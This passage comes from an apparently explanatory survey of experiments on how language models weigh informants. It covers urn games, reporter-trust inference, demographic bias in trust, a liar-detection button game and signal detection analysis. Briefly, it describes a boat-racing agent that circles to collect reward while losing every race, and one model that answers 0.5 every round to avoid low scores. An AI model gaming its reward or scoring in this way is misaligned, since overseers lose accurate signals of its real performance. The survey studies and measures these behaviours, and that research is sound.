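observed shift = intercept + slope × prescribed shift.

A calibrated listener has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope, or calibration slope, is how much the listener's belief shift increases for each additional unit of shift that Bayes' rule prescribes. In the example with the 90% and 60% sources, the observed shift is 1.30 for both, so the slope is 0. The listener therefore responds equally to two sources of different reliability, an error that could not be seen from the mean residual.

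Fitting this line to the seven finite rows of the table of stated accuracies gives a slope of 0.04 and an intercept of 1.66 for Gemma, and 0.19 and 3.01 for Qwen. Leaving out the 1% and 99% predictors, where the distortions are worst, raises the slopes only to 0.06 and 0.25. Gemma's shift towards the predictor's choice was therefore almost the same size whatever the stated accuracy. Qwen's shift varied with the stated accuracy, but only about a fifth to a quarter as much as it should have.

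The slope should be reported with the intercept. A listener who ignores every source and a listener who gives every source's claim a probability of 0.9 both have a slope of zero, but on yes/no questions that start at even odds, their intercepts are 0 and 2.20. A listener who moves one unit too far for every source has a perfect slope of 1, and only the intercept shows that it is credulous.

A line through averages also doesn't show how much the response varies between questions. Under the malicious hint, Qwen's average shift was 0.44, but the standard deviation across questions was 1.08, with many shifts in each direction. Part of that spread is sampling noise, since each question had only 200 hinted runs. The rest is there because the model treated the same declared liar differently depending on the subject of the question.

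## A reporter of unknown honesty: inferring how much the model trusted it

When a prompt omits a source's reliability, an experimenter can infer from the model's answers how reliable it assumed the source to be. Arnold and colleagues' urn game makes this possible because every step has an exact Bayesian answer.

### One chip seen and one chip reported

A share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn are blue. The prompt gives the model p and the prior probability of the red urn, then shows it one chip from the chosen urn. A simulated participant, the reporter, draws another chip from that urn and announces a colour, adding that they aren't sure how informative it is. The reporter names the true colour 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't mention this.

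The model first gives the probability of the red urn based on its own chip, then estimates the reporter's reliability and explains the estimate, and finally updates the probability to account for the report.

The researchers varied only the description of the reporter. The 22 versions were a plain "another participant", four irrelevant traits such as being left-handed, nine words for race, ethnicity or nationality, and eight combinations of race (Black or white), gender, and status (professor or elementary-school pupil). They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, each at low and high reasoning effort, plus Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 at one setting each. They ran 30 sessions per description for each of the ten configurations, a total of 6,600 sessions in English. The urns, chips and reports were the same for every configuration.

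### From a belief back to a reliability

Suppose the urns are 70% one colour and the reporter is truthful 80% of the time. If the red urn is in play, the reporter can announce red by drawing a red chip and telling the truth, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or by drawing a blue chip and misreporting it, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total is 0.62. The same sum for the blue urn is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A report of red should therefore raise the log-odds of the red urn by log(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49. A red chip that the model sees for itself is worth log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. In general, for a reporter of reliability q,

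shift = log( [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)] / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p] ).

To infer trust, one solves this equation for q. Let b be the probability that the observed shift would produce in a listener who started at even odds. Then

inferred reliability = (b − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Suppose a model starts at 50% and moves to 70% after its own red chip. If a report of red then moves it to 79.2%, its log-odds have risen by 0.49, b is 0.62, and the inferred reliability is 0.80. A model that stays at 70% has treated the reporter as no more reliable than a coin toss, and one that rises to 84.5% has treated the reporter as infallible. No reliability can explain a larger rise, because a report of a chip can't be stronger evidence than the chip itself.

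The method needs precise answers, since the answers for every reliability from 0.5 to 1 fall within those 14.5 percentage points. It also needs urns that differ clearly. An error of 0.01 in b becomes an error of 0.025 in the inferred reliability when the urns are 70% one colour, but 0.10 when they are 55%.

Arnold and colleagues could check the final belief against the reliability each model stated. In nine of the ten configurations the two typically agreed almost exactly, and they differed by more than 0.25 in log-odds in at most 5% of sessions. The exception was Haiku 4.5, with 20%. This shows that the models did the arithmetic, but the prompt had told them to use Bayes' rule, and they had just written down the reliability to put into it. They might not apply the same trust in an ordinary conversation, just as Claude Opus 4.5 didn't apply its knowledge of statistics in Pradhan and Goley's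 workplace conversation.

### What the models assumed

Many sessions gave a reliability of exactly 0.5, which means the report carries no information. The researchers call this declining to assess the reporter. At most 1.4% of sessions in any configuration gave a value above 0.5 but below 0.6. If 0.5 were the result of strong suspicion, milder suspicion should have produced some values of 0.55. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", so the researchers also ran a version without that definition. In that version, 11.7% of sessions still gave exactly 0.5 and none fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

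| Configuration | Exactly 0.5 | Another value | Exactly 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 39% | 2% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 8% | 92% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 23% | 77% | 0% |
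| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 27% | 5% | 3% |

Fable's row is short because a safety filter blocked 54% of its sessions before the model answered, and another 11% gave no usable answer.

The description of the reporter had its largest effect on Luna at high effort, which declined to assess 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. It trusted the Black reporters it did assess slightly more than the white ones (0.85 compared with 0.81). Terra at low effort declined white reporters more often than Black reporters (47% compared with 35%), and Opus never declined to assess anyone.

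The models' written explanations were a poor indicator of how much they trusted the reporter. The most common explanation was that the reporter had no track record, and it appeared alongside reliabilities from 0.5 to 1.0.

Declining is not obviously a mistake, since the models had no way to know that the true figure was 0.8. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for an unknown rate, treats every possible reliability as equally likely at the start. After n reports of which t were true, it gives (t + 1) / (n + 2), which is one half when there have been no reports. That starting point is too suspicious for most settings, since it assumes habitual liars are as common as habitual truth-tellers, and this reporter had seen the chip and had no stated reason to lie. But the prompt doesn't state the reporter's reliability, so there is no correct shift for a single round and no residual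 to calculate from it. The game can still show inconsistency. Nothing in it links race to honesty, so a model that treats a report as useful should not treat it as worthless when "white" is changed to "Black".

A twelve-round version does have a benchmark, a listener who follows Laplace's rule. The program scored each stated reliability by how well it predicted whether the report was true, and then revealed the reporter's chip. By the twelfth round the benchmark listener has seen eleven reports, and its estimate for a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time averages 0.75. Luna's estimate at low effort rose from 0.51 to 0.76, which was about right for the evidence it had, although below the true 0.80. In four of the five configurations given this version, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

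Scoring without revealing the chips had the opposite effect on Luna, which answered 0.5 in all twelve rounds. The scoring rule, 1 minus the squared error, helps explain this, because an answer of 0.5 always scores 0.75. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.84 on average with a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time, but only 0.48 with one who is truthful 20% of the time. A model that never learns which kind of reporter it has can avoid the risk of a low score by answering 0.5.

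### Averages that describe no session

Suppose a model ignores the reporter in half its sessions, which is equivalent to assuming a reliability of 0.5, and assumes a reliability of 0.9 in the other half. The mean reliability is 0.70. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1.10, or a reliability of 0.75. Both averages suggest moderate trust, which the model didn't show in any session.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answers. With the 70% urns, after a red chip and then a report of red, a model that always assumed a reliability of 0.70 would reach 76%. The mixed model would reach 82% in half its sessions and stay at 70% in the others. Someone who bets on the red urn only at a probability of 75% or more would always bet when using the first model, but only half the time when using the mixed model, on the same evidence.

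Terra at low effort is a real case. It gave 0.5 in 39% of sessions and 1.0 in 59%, so its average was about 0.80, the reporter's true reliability. Terra would look perfectly calibrated by that average, even though it either ignored the reporter or believed it completely in at least 98% of sessions. Averaging the shifts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because with 70% urns Terra's mean shift would be about 0.51, close to the correct 0.49.

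Mixtures can also hide unequal treatment. One of the configurations declined a Black male professor in 27% of sessions and a white one in 10%, yet both received a mean reliability of 0.77, because the model trusted the Black professor more when it did assess him. To prevent such offsetting, Arnold and colleagues split the average into two parts. If a model declines a share π of reporters and gives the rest a mean reliability d, then

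mean reliability = (1 − π)d + π/2.

For Luna at high effort, this gives 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white ones. The gap comes entirely from the declines, since d was higher for Black reporters. An audit that dropped declined cases would therefore report a small advantage for Black reporters, even though the model ignored them five times as often as white reporters.

The same split shows that a warning mainly made Luna stop using many of the reports. When the researchers told Luna at low effort that the reporter was not always accurate, its mean trust in the reporters it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But it declined 72% of Black reporters, up from 34%, and 37% of white reporters, up from 13%. An overall average would have made it look as if Luna had become moderately more careful with everyone.

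An experiment without urns shows another kind of mixture. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a hypothesis about an everyday scene and then a sentence that made it more or less likely. The prompt introduced the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, the second wording moved the models' probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less on average. In seven of the configurations, it also made probabilities move the wrong way more often, so the lower average came partly from reversals and not only from a mild discount for hearsay. Jhang does not say how large the movements should have been.

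### General caution mistaken for distrust

Inferring reliability from a belief assumes the model weighs all other evidence correctly. Suppose a listener accepts that the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, but moves only half as far as it should on any evidence. With 70% urns, the report moves its log odds by 0.24 instead of 0.49, and the formula gives an inferred reliability of 0.65. The listener seems to distrust the reporter, although it underreacts just as much to a chip it sees for itself.

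The listener's response to its own chip can be used to correct the error. The corrected shift is the shift for the report divided by the shift for the chip, multiplied by 0.85, the shift the chip should have produced. The formula is then applied to this corrected shift.

| Listener | Shift for own chip | Shift for report | Reliability inferred from report alone | Reliability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
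| Assumes 0.80, weighs evidence correctly | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Assumes 0.80, halves all evidence | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Assumes 0.65, weighs evidence correctly | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Assumes 0.65, doubles all evidence | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The last listener would pass as calibrated without the correction, because its distrust and its overreaction cancel out.

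General caution can't explain the low trust in most of the urn sessions, since nine of the ten configurations updated almost perfectly on their own chip. The exception, Haiku 4.5, was typically off by 0.17, a fifth of the correct update for one chip with 70% urns, so its inferred reliabilities are less certain.

A model may also give less weight to its earlier belief when a new claim arrives, as Kawada and Kellis found with arithmetic problems. An experimenter can control for this by following the same chip with a report of red in one prompt and a report of blue in another. The earlier belief contributes equally to both final log-odds, so half the difference between them is the effect of the report.

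The evidence used for the correction should take the same form as the claim. Li and colleagues measured how firmly models held an estimate of a coin's bias by comparing the weight they gave earlier tosses with the weight they gave new ones. Because this measure is a ratio, a tendency to underreact to all evidence cancels out, as it does with the chips. An ideal listener would give 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the prompt listed the earlier tosses or gave only their totals. Across nine models, the 64 earlier tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when given as totals. The urn game largely avoids this problem because a chip and a report of a chip are both single statements.

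### What behaviour can and cannot reveal about trust

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) offers another way to separate caution from distrust, which is to make a signal rarer without changing how strongly it favours one possibility over another. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the signal's probabilities under each possibility, so a listener who fully trusts the stated process should respond as before. A listener who suspects that something else produced the signal should respond less, because the rarer the signal is under the stated process, the more likely it is to have come from elsewhere. For example, a text message asking for money looks more like a scam when it comes from an acquaintance who would hardly ever ask than from a relative.

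In the urn game, this would mean comparing a pair of urns with 60% and 20% red chips to a pair with 6% and 2%. In both pairs, drawing a red chip triples the odds that the urn is the one with more red. Suppose two listeners hear a report of red. One believes the reporter is truthful 80% of the time and weighs evidence correctly. The other trusts the reporter completely but gives all evidence half its proper weight.

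| Urns | Distrustful listener's belief | Cautious listener's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% red | 64% | 63% |
| 6% and 2% red | 53% | 63% |

Both listeners start from even odds. With the first pair of urns, their beliefs are almost impossible to tell apart. With the second pair, red chips are so rare that most reports of red would be false, and only the distrustful listener's belief falls.

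Noor and Yang prove that a listener who fails this test, but meets their other conditions for Bayesian updating, acts as though the signal came from the stated process with some probability and from an alternative process otherwise. The urn reporter fits this description because being truthful 80% of the time is the same as reading out the chip 60% of the time and otherwise naming a colour at random. Their theorems concern idealized agents, not language models. A model might also respond differently to the second pair of urns because it handles small probabilities badly, so a test on language models should include a case where the model sees a rare chip for itself.

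Trust can also leave no trace in behaviour. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, which models people taking advice from an AI, contains a proof for an adviser that reports log-odds instead of a bare answer. If the true answer is yes, the adviser's log-odds ℓ follow a normal distribution with mean τ and variance 2τ, and if it is no, the mean is −τ. A more capable adviser has a larger τ. The log of the likelihood ratio for a message ℓ is

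[(ℓ + τ)² − (ℓ − τ)²] / 4τ = ℓ.

The capability τ cancels, so a person who thinks the AI is brilliant and one who thinks it is mediocre should update by the same amount on its advice. A weak forecaster whose probabilities are calibrated will seldom give a probability of 90%, but will be right 90% of the time when it does. If trust means a belief about the adviser's precision, we cannot infer it from how people respond to the advice.

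The proof assumes that the person regards the AI's probabilities as calibrated and its evidence as independent of their own. When the two share evidence, the correct weight on the AI's log-odds does depend on τ, according to the paper's formula. If the person and the AI are equally capable and the person already has half of the AI's evidence, the correct weight is 0.67. With the same overlap, a person who believed the AI was half as capable would give it a weight of 0.57.

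For this reason, the paper applies its trust multiplier only after the updating. It estimates that crowd workers who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 times the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. This figure measures the weight the workers gave the evidence, not what they believed about the AI. A test meant to infer a language model's opinion of an informant should therefore have the informant make a bare claim, such as the colour of a chip, instead of giving a probability.

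## Catching liars and clearing honest reporters: tests with matched histories

The reporter in the urn game was equally truthful in every round, but real informants can change. A sensor breaks, or someone takes over a dependable account. When reports start to look different, a listener has to work out whether the source has become unreliable or the world has changed. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game in which the reports alone can never show which has happened, but one extra line of evidence always does. Given that line, three language models recognised 94% to 100% of lying sources, but they also accused 20% to 48% of honest ones of lying.

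### One set of reports, two explanations

In each round the player presses one of two buttons. One button pays a point and the other pays nothing, but the player learns the result only from a scorekeeper. Through round 4 the scorekeeper is accurate and the payouts stay the same. After round 4 the payouts may have swapped, the scorekeeper may have begun to report the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. A scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. A short history under these rules might look like this:

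| Round | Button pressed | Scorekeeper's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0 points |
| 2 | B | 1 point |
| 3 | B | 1 point |
| 4 | T | 0 points |
| 5 | T | 1 point |
| 6 | B | 0 points |
| 7 | H | 1 point |
| 8 | K | 0 points |

Button B paid in the first four rounds and button T did not. From round 5 the reports reverse. Either the payouts swapped and the scorekeeper is honest, or B still pays and the scorekeeper is lying. Playing on would not help, because both explanations predict the same report for every future press of B or T. The likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so the reports are no evidence for either. (H and K are a new pair of buttons, which matter only for a later test.)

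Suppose an independent check then shows that round 6 gave 1 point. The scorekeeper reported 0, so the scorekeeper is lying and B's rewards have not changed. If the check had shown 0 points, the scorekeeper would be honest and the rewards would have swapped. Nik Khah calls such a line a verified record. One record is enough because the rules exclude a scorekeeper who lies only sometimes.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of the puzzle for programs that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one of its examples, a program trained on a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets, collecting a high reward while losing every race.

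The proof uses a double reversal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a function C turns each true reward r into the reward the program observes, C(r). In the button game, C(x) = x for an honest scorekeeper and C(x) = 1 − x for a lying one. In a second world, every true reward is 1 − r and the corruption function is C(1 − x), so the program observes C(1 − (1 − r)), which equals C(r). Because its observations are the same in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both, and the more reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Define a strategy's loss as its shortfall from the best possible play. If the corruption function can be anything, every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst strategy.

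Everitt and colleagues propose richer data, which lets the program learn about a reward from places other than the one where it collects that reward. Suppose at most q places give corrupt information. The program can still learn every true reward if it can check each reward from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places, since a majority of those must be right. A verified record is a check from a safe place. But the theorem shows only that there is a strategy for learning the truth from such data, and a language model might not follow it.

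### The flip rule

An obvious shortcut is to accuse the scorekeeper whenever the reports flip. Two things can change after round 4, which gives four situations.

| Payouts | Scorekeeper | Do the reports flip? | Verdict of the flip rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | Honest | No | Honest | Yes |
| Swapped | Honest | Yes | Lying | No |
| Stayed | Lying | Yes | Lying | Yes |
| Swapped | Lying | No | Honest | No |

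The reports flip if either the payouts swap or the scorekeeper starts lying. If both happen, the changes cancel and the reports don't flip. The flip rule is therefore right in two of the four situations, and its accuracy is exactly 0.500 when there are equal numbers of each.

The situations form two pairs of matched histories. An honest scorekeeper with swapped payouts produces the same reports as a liar with unchanged payouts, and an honest scorekeeper with unchanged payouts produces the same reports as a liar with swapped ones. Nik Khah generated both members of each pair from a single history, so their prompts match character for character except in the record. Any strategy that ignores the record gives both members the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them and scores 0.500. This applies to always accusing, always clearing, and relying on a quirk of the wording that the experimenter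 never noticed. The record's number alone doesn't reveal the answer either, because it is 0 as often as 1 in every situation, so a model has to compare it with the report.

### The experiment

Nik Khah created 64 scenarios, called worlds, which varied the button letters, the button that paid first, the round checked against the record (5 or 6) and the letter that stood for "honest" in the answer. Each world appeared in all four situations and in four wordings: a terse log, meeting minutes, a prose narrative and a sports commentary. Each accuracy figure therefore comes from 256 prompts.

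The three open models, all from 2024, were Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta. They had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Nik Khah took the more probable of the two answer letters as the model's answer.

A low score could mean that a model reasoned badly from the record or that it never understood the game. Several control versions of each prompt help distinguish these explanations. One version omits the record, which leaves no correct answer and shows what the model assumes by default. Another also omits the record but states outright what happened after round 4, so any error must come from misreading. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, scored only 0.620 on this version, and Nik Khah disregarded its other results. A third version gives both the answer and the record. No model should do better with the record alone than with both,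 and if one does, the prompt may be leaking the answer.

The table gives each model's accuracy with the record, followed in brackets by its accuracy with the answer printed.

| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, payouts stayed | 0.844 (1.000) | 0.617 (1.000) | 0.742 (0.961) |
| Honest, payouts swapped | 0.758 (0.957) | 0.418 (0.887) | 0.523 (0.742) |
| Lying, payouts stayed | 0.934 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.996 (1.000) |
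| Lying, payouts swapped | 0.938 (0.992) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.996 (0.980) |
| Honest-reporter penalty | 0.135 | 0.482 | 0.363 |

The honest-reporter penalty, which is the average accuracy on liars minus the average accuracy on honest scorekeepers, is positive for all three models. The most striking errors come from the case where nothing changed. The reports never flipped and the record confirmed one of them, yet Qwen 72B called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time and Llama did so 26% of the time.

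The flip rule can't explain this. With the record, all three models agreed with the rule only 52% to 56% of the time, whereas a model that followed it would have agreed nearly always. The rule does describe the models' defaults fairly well. Without a record, Qwen 72B accused the scorekeeper in every history where the reports flipped and in 19% of those where they did not.

When the reports had flipped, adding a record that cleared the scorekeeper reduced accusations, as it should. Qwen 72B's fell from 100% to 58% and Llama's from 83% to 48%. But when nothing had changed, adding such a record raised accusations from 19% to 38% for Qwen 72B and from 16% to 26% for Llama. Qwen 32B's accusations fell in both cases. When the prompt already stated that the scorekeeper was honest, adding a record that agreed with the scorekeeper also lowered Llama's accuracy, from 0.961 to 0.707. Perhaps the models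 take any mention of a check as a sign that something needed checking, since people seldom bring up an audit when all is well, but nobody has tested that explanation.

A strong prior suspicion of scorekeepers would not justify these errors, because a decisive record should override any prior short of certainty. Nik Khah also added a line stating that payout swaps were about as common as lying. When the scorekeeper was honest and the payouts were swapped, this changed accuracy by −0.086 for Qwen 32B, 0.000 for Qwen 72B and +0.027 for Llama. This test is weak because a line that mentions lying might itself arouse suspicion.

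### Rounds, letters and wordings

Accuracy on honest scorekeepers also depended on details unrelated to honesty. At first Nik Khah could not tell which details mattered, because in the original 64 worlds the checked round and the letter for "honest" both depended on whether the world's number was odd or even. Whenever round 6 was checked, "honest" was the second of the two answer letters. Trouble with round 6 and a bias against the second letter would therefore have produced the same scores. Nik Khah found the flaw before writing up the results, built a second set of worlds with the letters reversed, and ran the prompts with records again. Together the two sets contain every combination of round and letter equally often.

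The two model families were sensitive to different details. With honest scorekeepers, a record of round 6 instead of round 5 lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 percentage points for Qwen 32B and by 33 to 35 for Qwen 72B, while the letter had no clear effect on either. For Llama, making "honest" the later letter lowered accuracy by 21.5 to 32 points, and the round mattered less. With lying scorekeepers, neither detail changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.5 points. Nik Khah does not explain the difference between the families.

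Wording also mattered, and it reversed the main result for Qwen 32B. When the history was written as meeting minutes, the model caught every liar but cleared only 55% of honest scorekeepers, a penalty of 0.45. When it was written as a prose narrative, the model cleared every honest scorekeeper but caught only 74% of liars, a penalty of −0.26. The overall figure of 0.135 averages over both patterns, so it does not reliably predict how Qwen 32B would treat an honest source in a particular document. Qwen 72B and Llama had a positive penalty in every wording.

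### Which results survive the author's own rules

Before the main run, Nik Khah set rules for discarding doubtful results. One discards a score if the model got less than 0.90 with the answer printed. Another discards a score that is higher with the record alone than with both the record and the printed answer. The rules didn't specify whether they applied to a model's overall score or to each situation separately. Every result for the three large models passes if the rules are applied to overall scores, but four fail if they are applied to each situation: Qwen 72B's score for honest scorekeepers with swapped payouts, both of Llama's scores for honest scorekeepers, and Llama's score for liars with swapped payouts, which fails by one prompt in 256.

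On the stricter reading, Qwen 32B's penalty holds in full, Qwen 72B's holds only where nothing changed (0.617, compared with 1.000 for liars), and Llama's does not hold. Rejecting Llama's penalty is probably too harsh where nothing changed. Llama broke the rule there because adding the record to the printed answer lowered its score to 0.707, below the 0.742 it got from the record alone. The rule was meant to catch leaks, and a leak would not make a model label a source dishonest when the prompt had just declared it honest. Llama's score with swapped payouts is more doubtful, since the model misread a quarter of those prompts even when they included the answer.

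Nik Khah had also predicted that Qwen 72B would score 0.65 on honest scorekeepers with swapped payouts, assuming that an early score of 0.422 on 16 worlds was partly bad luck. The model scored 0.418 on the 64 worlds.

### What a one-letter verdict leaves out

These are old models by 2026 standards, and many newer ones write out their reasoning before they answer. Nik Khah acknowledges that written reasoning might help a model to clear honest scorekeepers. But it might just change how readily the model accuses. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) had models judge whether written texts were deceptive. Step-by-step reasoning led smaller models to label more texts as deceptive, while GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 leaned towards "truthful" with every type of prompt. In the button game, a Llama model of about the same size leaned towards accusation, so neither tendency is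 a fixed trait of the family.

A model's verdict about a source may also have little influence on what the model does next. In a separate prompt with the same history, Nik Khah asked which of the two new buttons gives a point. If the scorekeeper in the history above is lying, the report of 1 point for H and 0 for K means that K gives the point. When the models had correctly identified the liar, the Qwen models chose the button the liar had reported as 0 only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama chose it 37% to 44% of the time. Otherwise the models chose as though the liar had told the truth, much as the small Qwen model in Guo and colleagues' experiment moved towards the answers of a predictor described as never right.

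The model's choice of button measures its trust more directly than its verdict on the scorekeeper does, because the choice shows whether the model believes the scorekeeper's reports. The same models look too suspicious when asked about the scorekeeper and far too trusting when asked about the buttons. An evaluation with only one of the two questions would detect only one of these errors.

### Separating ability from readiness to accuse

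The honest-reporter penalty shows whether a model tends to trust or distrust sources, but not how well it can tell liars from honest ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) includes lie detection among the theory's applications.

The theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number, which is higher on average for liars than for honest sources. The listener accuses a source whenever the number exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the listener catches more liars but also accuses more honest sources.

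Let H be the share of liars the listener accuses (the hit rate) and F the share of honest sources it accuses (the false-alarm rate). Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The first quantity, pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average evidence for liars and for honest sources, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for a listener who can't tell the two apart. The second is the criterion, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative criterion means the listener is more inclined to accuse than to clear.

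Suppose one listener accuses 90% of liars and 30% of honest sources, and another accuses 70% of liars and 10% of honest sources. If half the sources lie, both listeners are right 80% of the time. Both have a d′ of 1.81, so they are equally good at telling liars from honest sources. But the first has a criterion of −0.38, a bias toward accusing, and the second has a criterion of +0.38, a bias toward trusting.

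The two listeners are equally accurate only because half the sources lie. If only a quarter lie, the first listener's accuracy falls to 75% and the second's rises to 85%, although neither listener has changed. Researchers who study human lie detection have the same problem. In two of the experiments in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, about a quarter of the trials contained lies, so a participant who called everyone honest would have been about 75% accurate. The researchers therefore used d′.

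The proportion of liars matters even more to anyone who acts on a model's accusations. In the button game, half the scorekeepers lied. If only one in twenty had lied, and Qwen 72B had accused liars and honest scorekeepers at the same rates, about 90% of its accusations would have been false.

Nik Khah does not report d′ or criteria, but both can be calculated from the published accuracies. The calculations below pool the two situations with liars and, separately, the two with honest scorekeepers.

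| Model | Accuracy | Liars accused | Honest accused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 0.868 | 93.6% | 19.9% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 70B | 0.814 | 99.6% | 36.8% | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.759 | 100% | 48.2% | 3.1 (corrected) | −1.5 (corrected) |

Qwen 32B is more accurate than Llama, but Llama has the higher d′. There are good reasons not to take the d′ values at face value. If they were reliable, they would mean that Llama is better at distinguishing liars from honest scorekeepers but uses a threshold that is much too low. Improving it would then require raising the threshold, not teaching it to read records.

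### How far to believe a single d′

Qwen 72B caught every liar, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ needs a correction. The table adds half a case to each side, the same correction that keeps log-odds finite. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe it for d′. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, a study of people judging videos of liars and truth-tellers, instead replaced rates of 1 with 0.99. That would give Qwen 72B a d′ of 2.4, the same as Qwen 32B, instead of 3.1. The corrected value also depends on the number of prompts. With ten times as many, it would rise to about 3.8 if the model still caught every liar. A few errors can also change d′ noticeably when rates are nearly perfect. Llama missed two liars in 512 prompts, and two more misses would have lowered its d′ from 3.0 to about 2.8 while barely affecting its accuracy.

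Pooling causes a more serious problem. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against combining people's data before calculating d′ unless they have similar ability and criteria. The same caution applies to one model whose criterion varies from prompt to prompt. Separating the two pairs of matched histories leaves Llama's d′ higher than Qwen 32B's in each, but separating the four wordings reverses the order. All values below use the half-case correction.

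| Wording | Qwen 32B: liars / honest accused | d′ | Criterion | Llama 70B: liars / honest accused | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | 100% / 12% | 3.8 | −0.7 | 100% / 47% | 2.7 | −1.3 |
| Log | 100% / 23% | 3.4 | −1.0 | 100% / 27% | 3.3 | −1.0 |
| Minutes | 100% / 45% | 2.8 | −1.3 | 100% / 47% | 2.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose | 74% / 0% | 3.3 | +1.0 | 98% / 27% | 2.7 | −0.7 |

Qwen 32B has a higher d′ than Llama in all four wordings, though only just in two of them, but a lower d′ when the wordings are pooled. It misses liars only in the prose narrative and accuses honest scorekeepers only in the other wordings, because its criterion moved from −1.3 in the minutes to +1.0 in the prose. Pooling combines both kinds of error, which makes this shift in criterion look like poor ability. Llama's criterion varied less, so pooling lowered its d′ less. The disagreement between accuracy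 and d′ is therefore not good evidence that Llama is the better lie detector.

The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence varies equally for liars and honest sources, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test this. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption on a different task, in which three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions. The evidence was the probability each model gave to its own answer. It varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its words). The estimated ratio of the standard deviation for wrong answers to that for correct answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, where equal variances would give 1.

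Differences of this size could matter in lie detection. Suppose the standard deviation of the evidence for honest sources is only 0.6 times that of the evidence for liars. One listener accuses 90% of liars and 30% of honest sources, and another accuses 70% and 10%. A version of d′ that allows for unequal variances gives 1.94 for the first listener and 1.57 for the second. The ordinary formula gives 1.81 for both, so using it would obscure a real difference in ability.

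Varying the threshold would avoid much of this. Nik Khah counted an answer as an accusation whenever the letter for "lying" was the more probable of the two. Requiring a probability of at least 60%, then 80%, then 95% would give a series of hit and false-alarm rates that trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, the area under this curve is the proportion of times the listener would pick out the liar if it saw one liar and one honest source together. The area can be calculated without assuming equal variances, and perfect rates need no correction. The curve would also show whether a stricter threshold could eliminate most of the false accusations while still catching the liars. For Qwen 32B, this check would have to be done separately for each wording, because a stricter threshold would improve the results for the minutes but worsen those for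 the prose.

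## Correlations between belief change and source quality

News sites don't come with a stated accuracy, so researchers can't use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how far a model's belief should shift when it reads that a site gave a particular answer. The belief should still shift more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one, which researchers can test by correlating the size of the shift with the source's reliability. In the largest such test, the correlation was almost zero for all 13 models. In another, with advisers who stood to earn a bonus, it reached 0.9 for some models. Neither result alone shows whether a model trusts its sources to the right degree, because the correlation can be perfect even when every shift is far too large, and close to zero even when a model weighs sources well.

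### Claims from 132 news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark built from 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some came from existing sets of trivia and common-sense questions, and some from real web searches. Others asked about old opinion polls and national statistics that models were unlikely to have memorised, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984.

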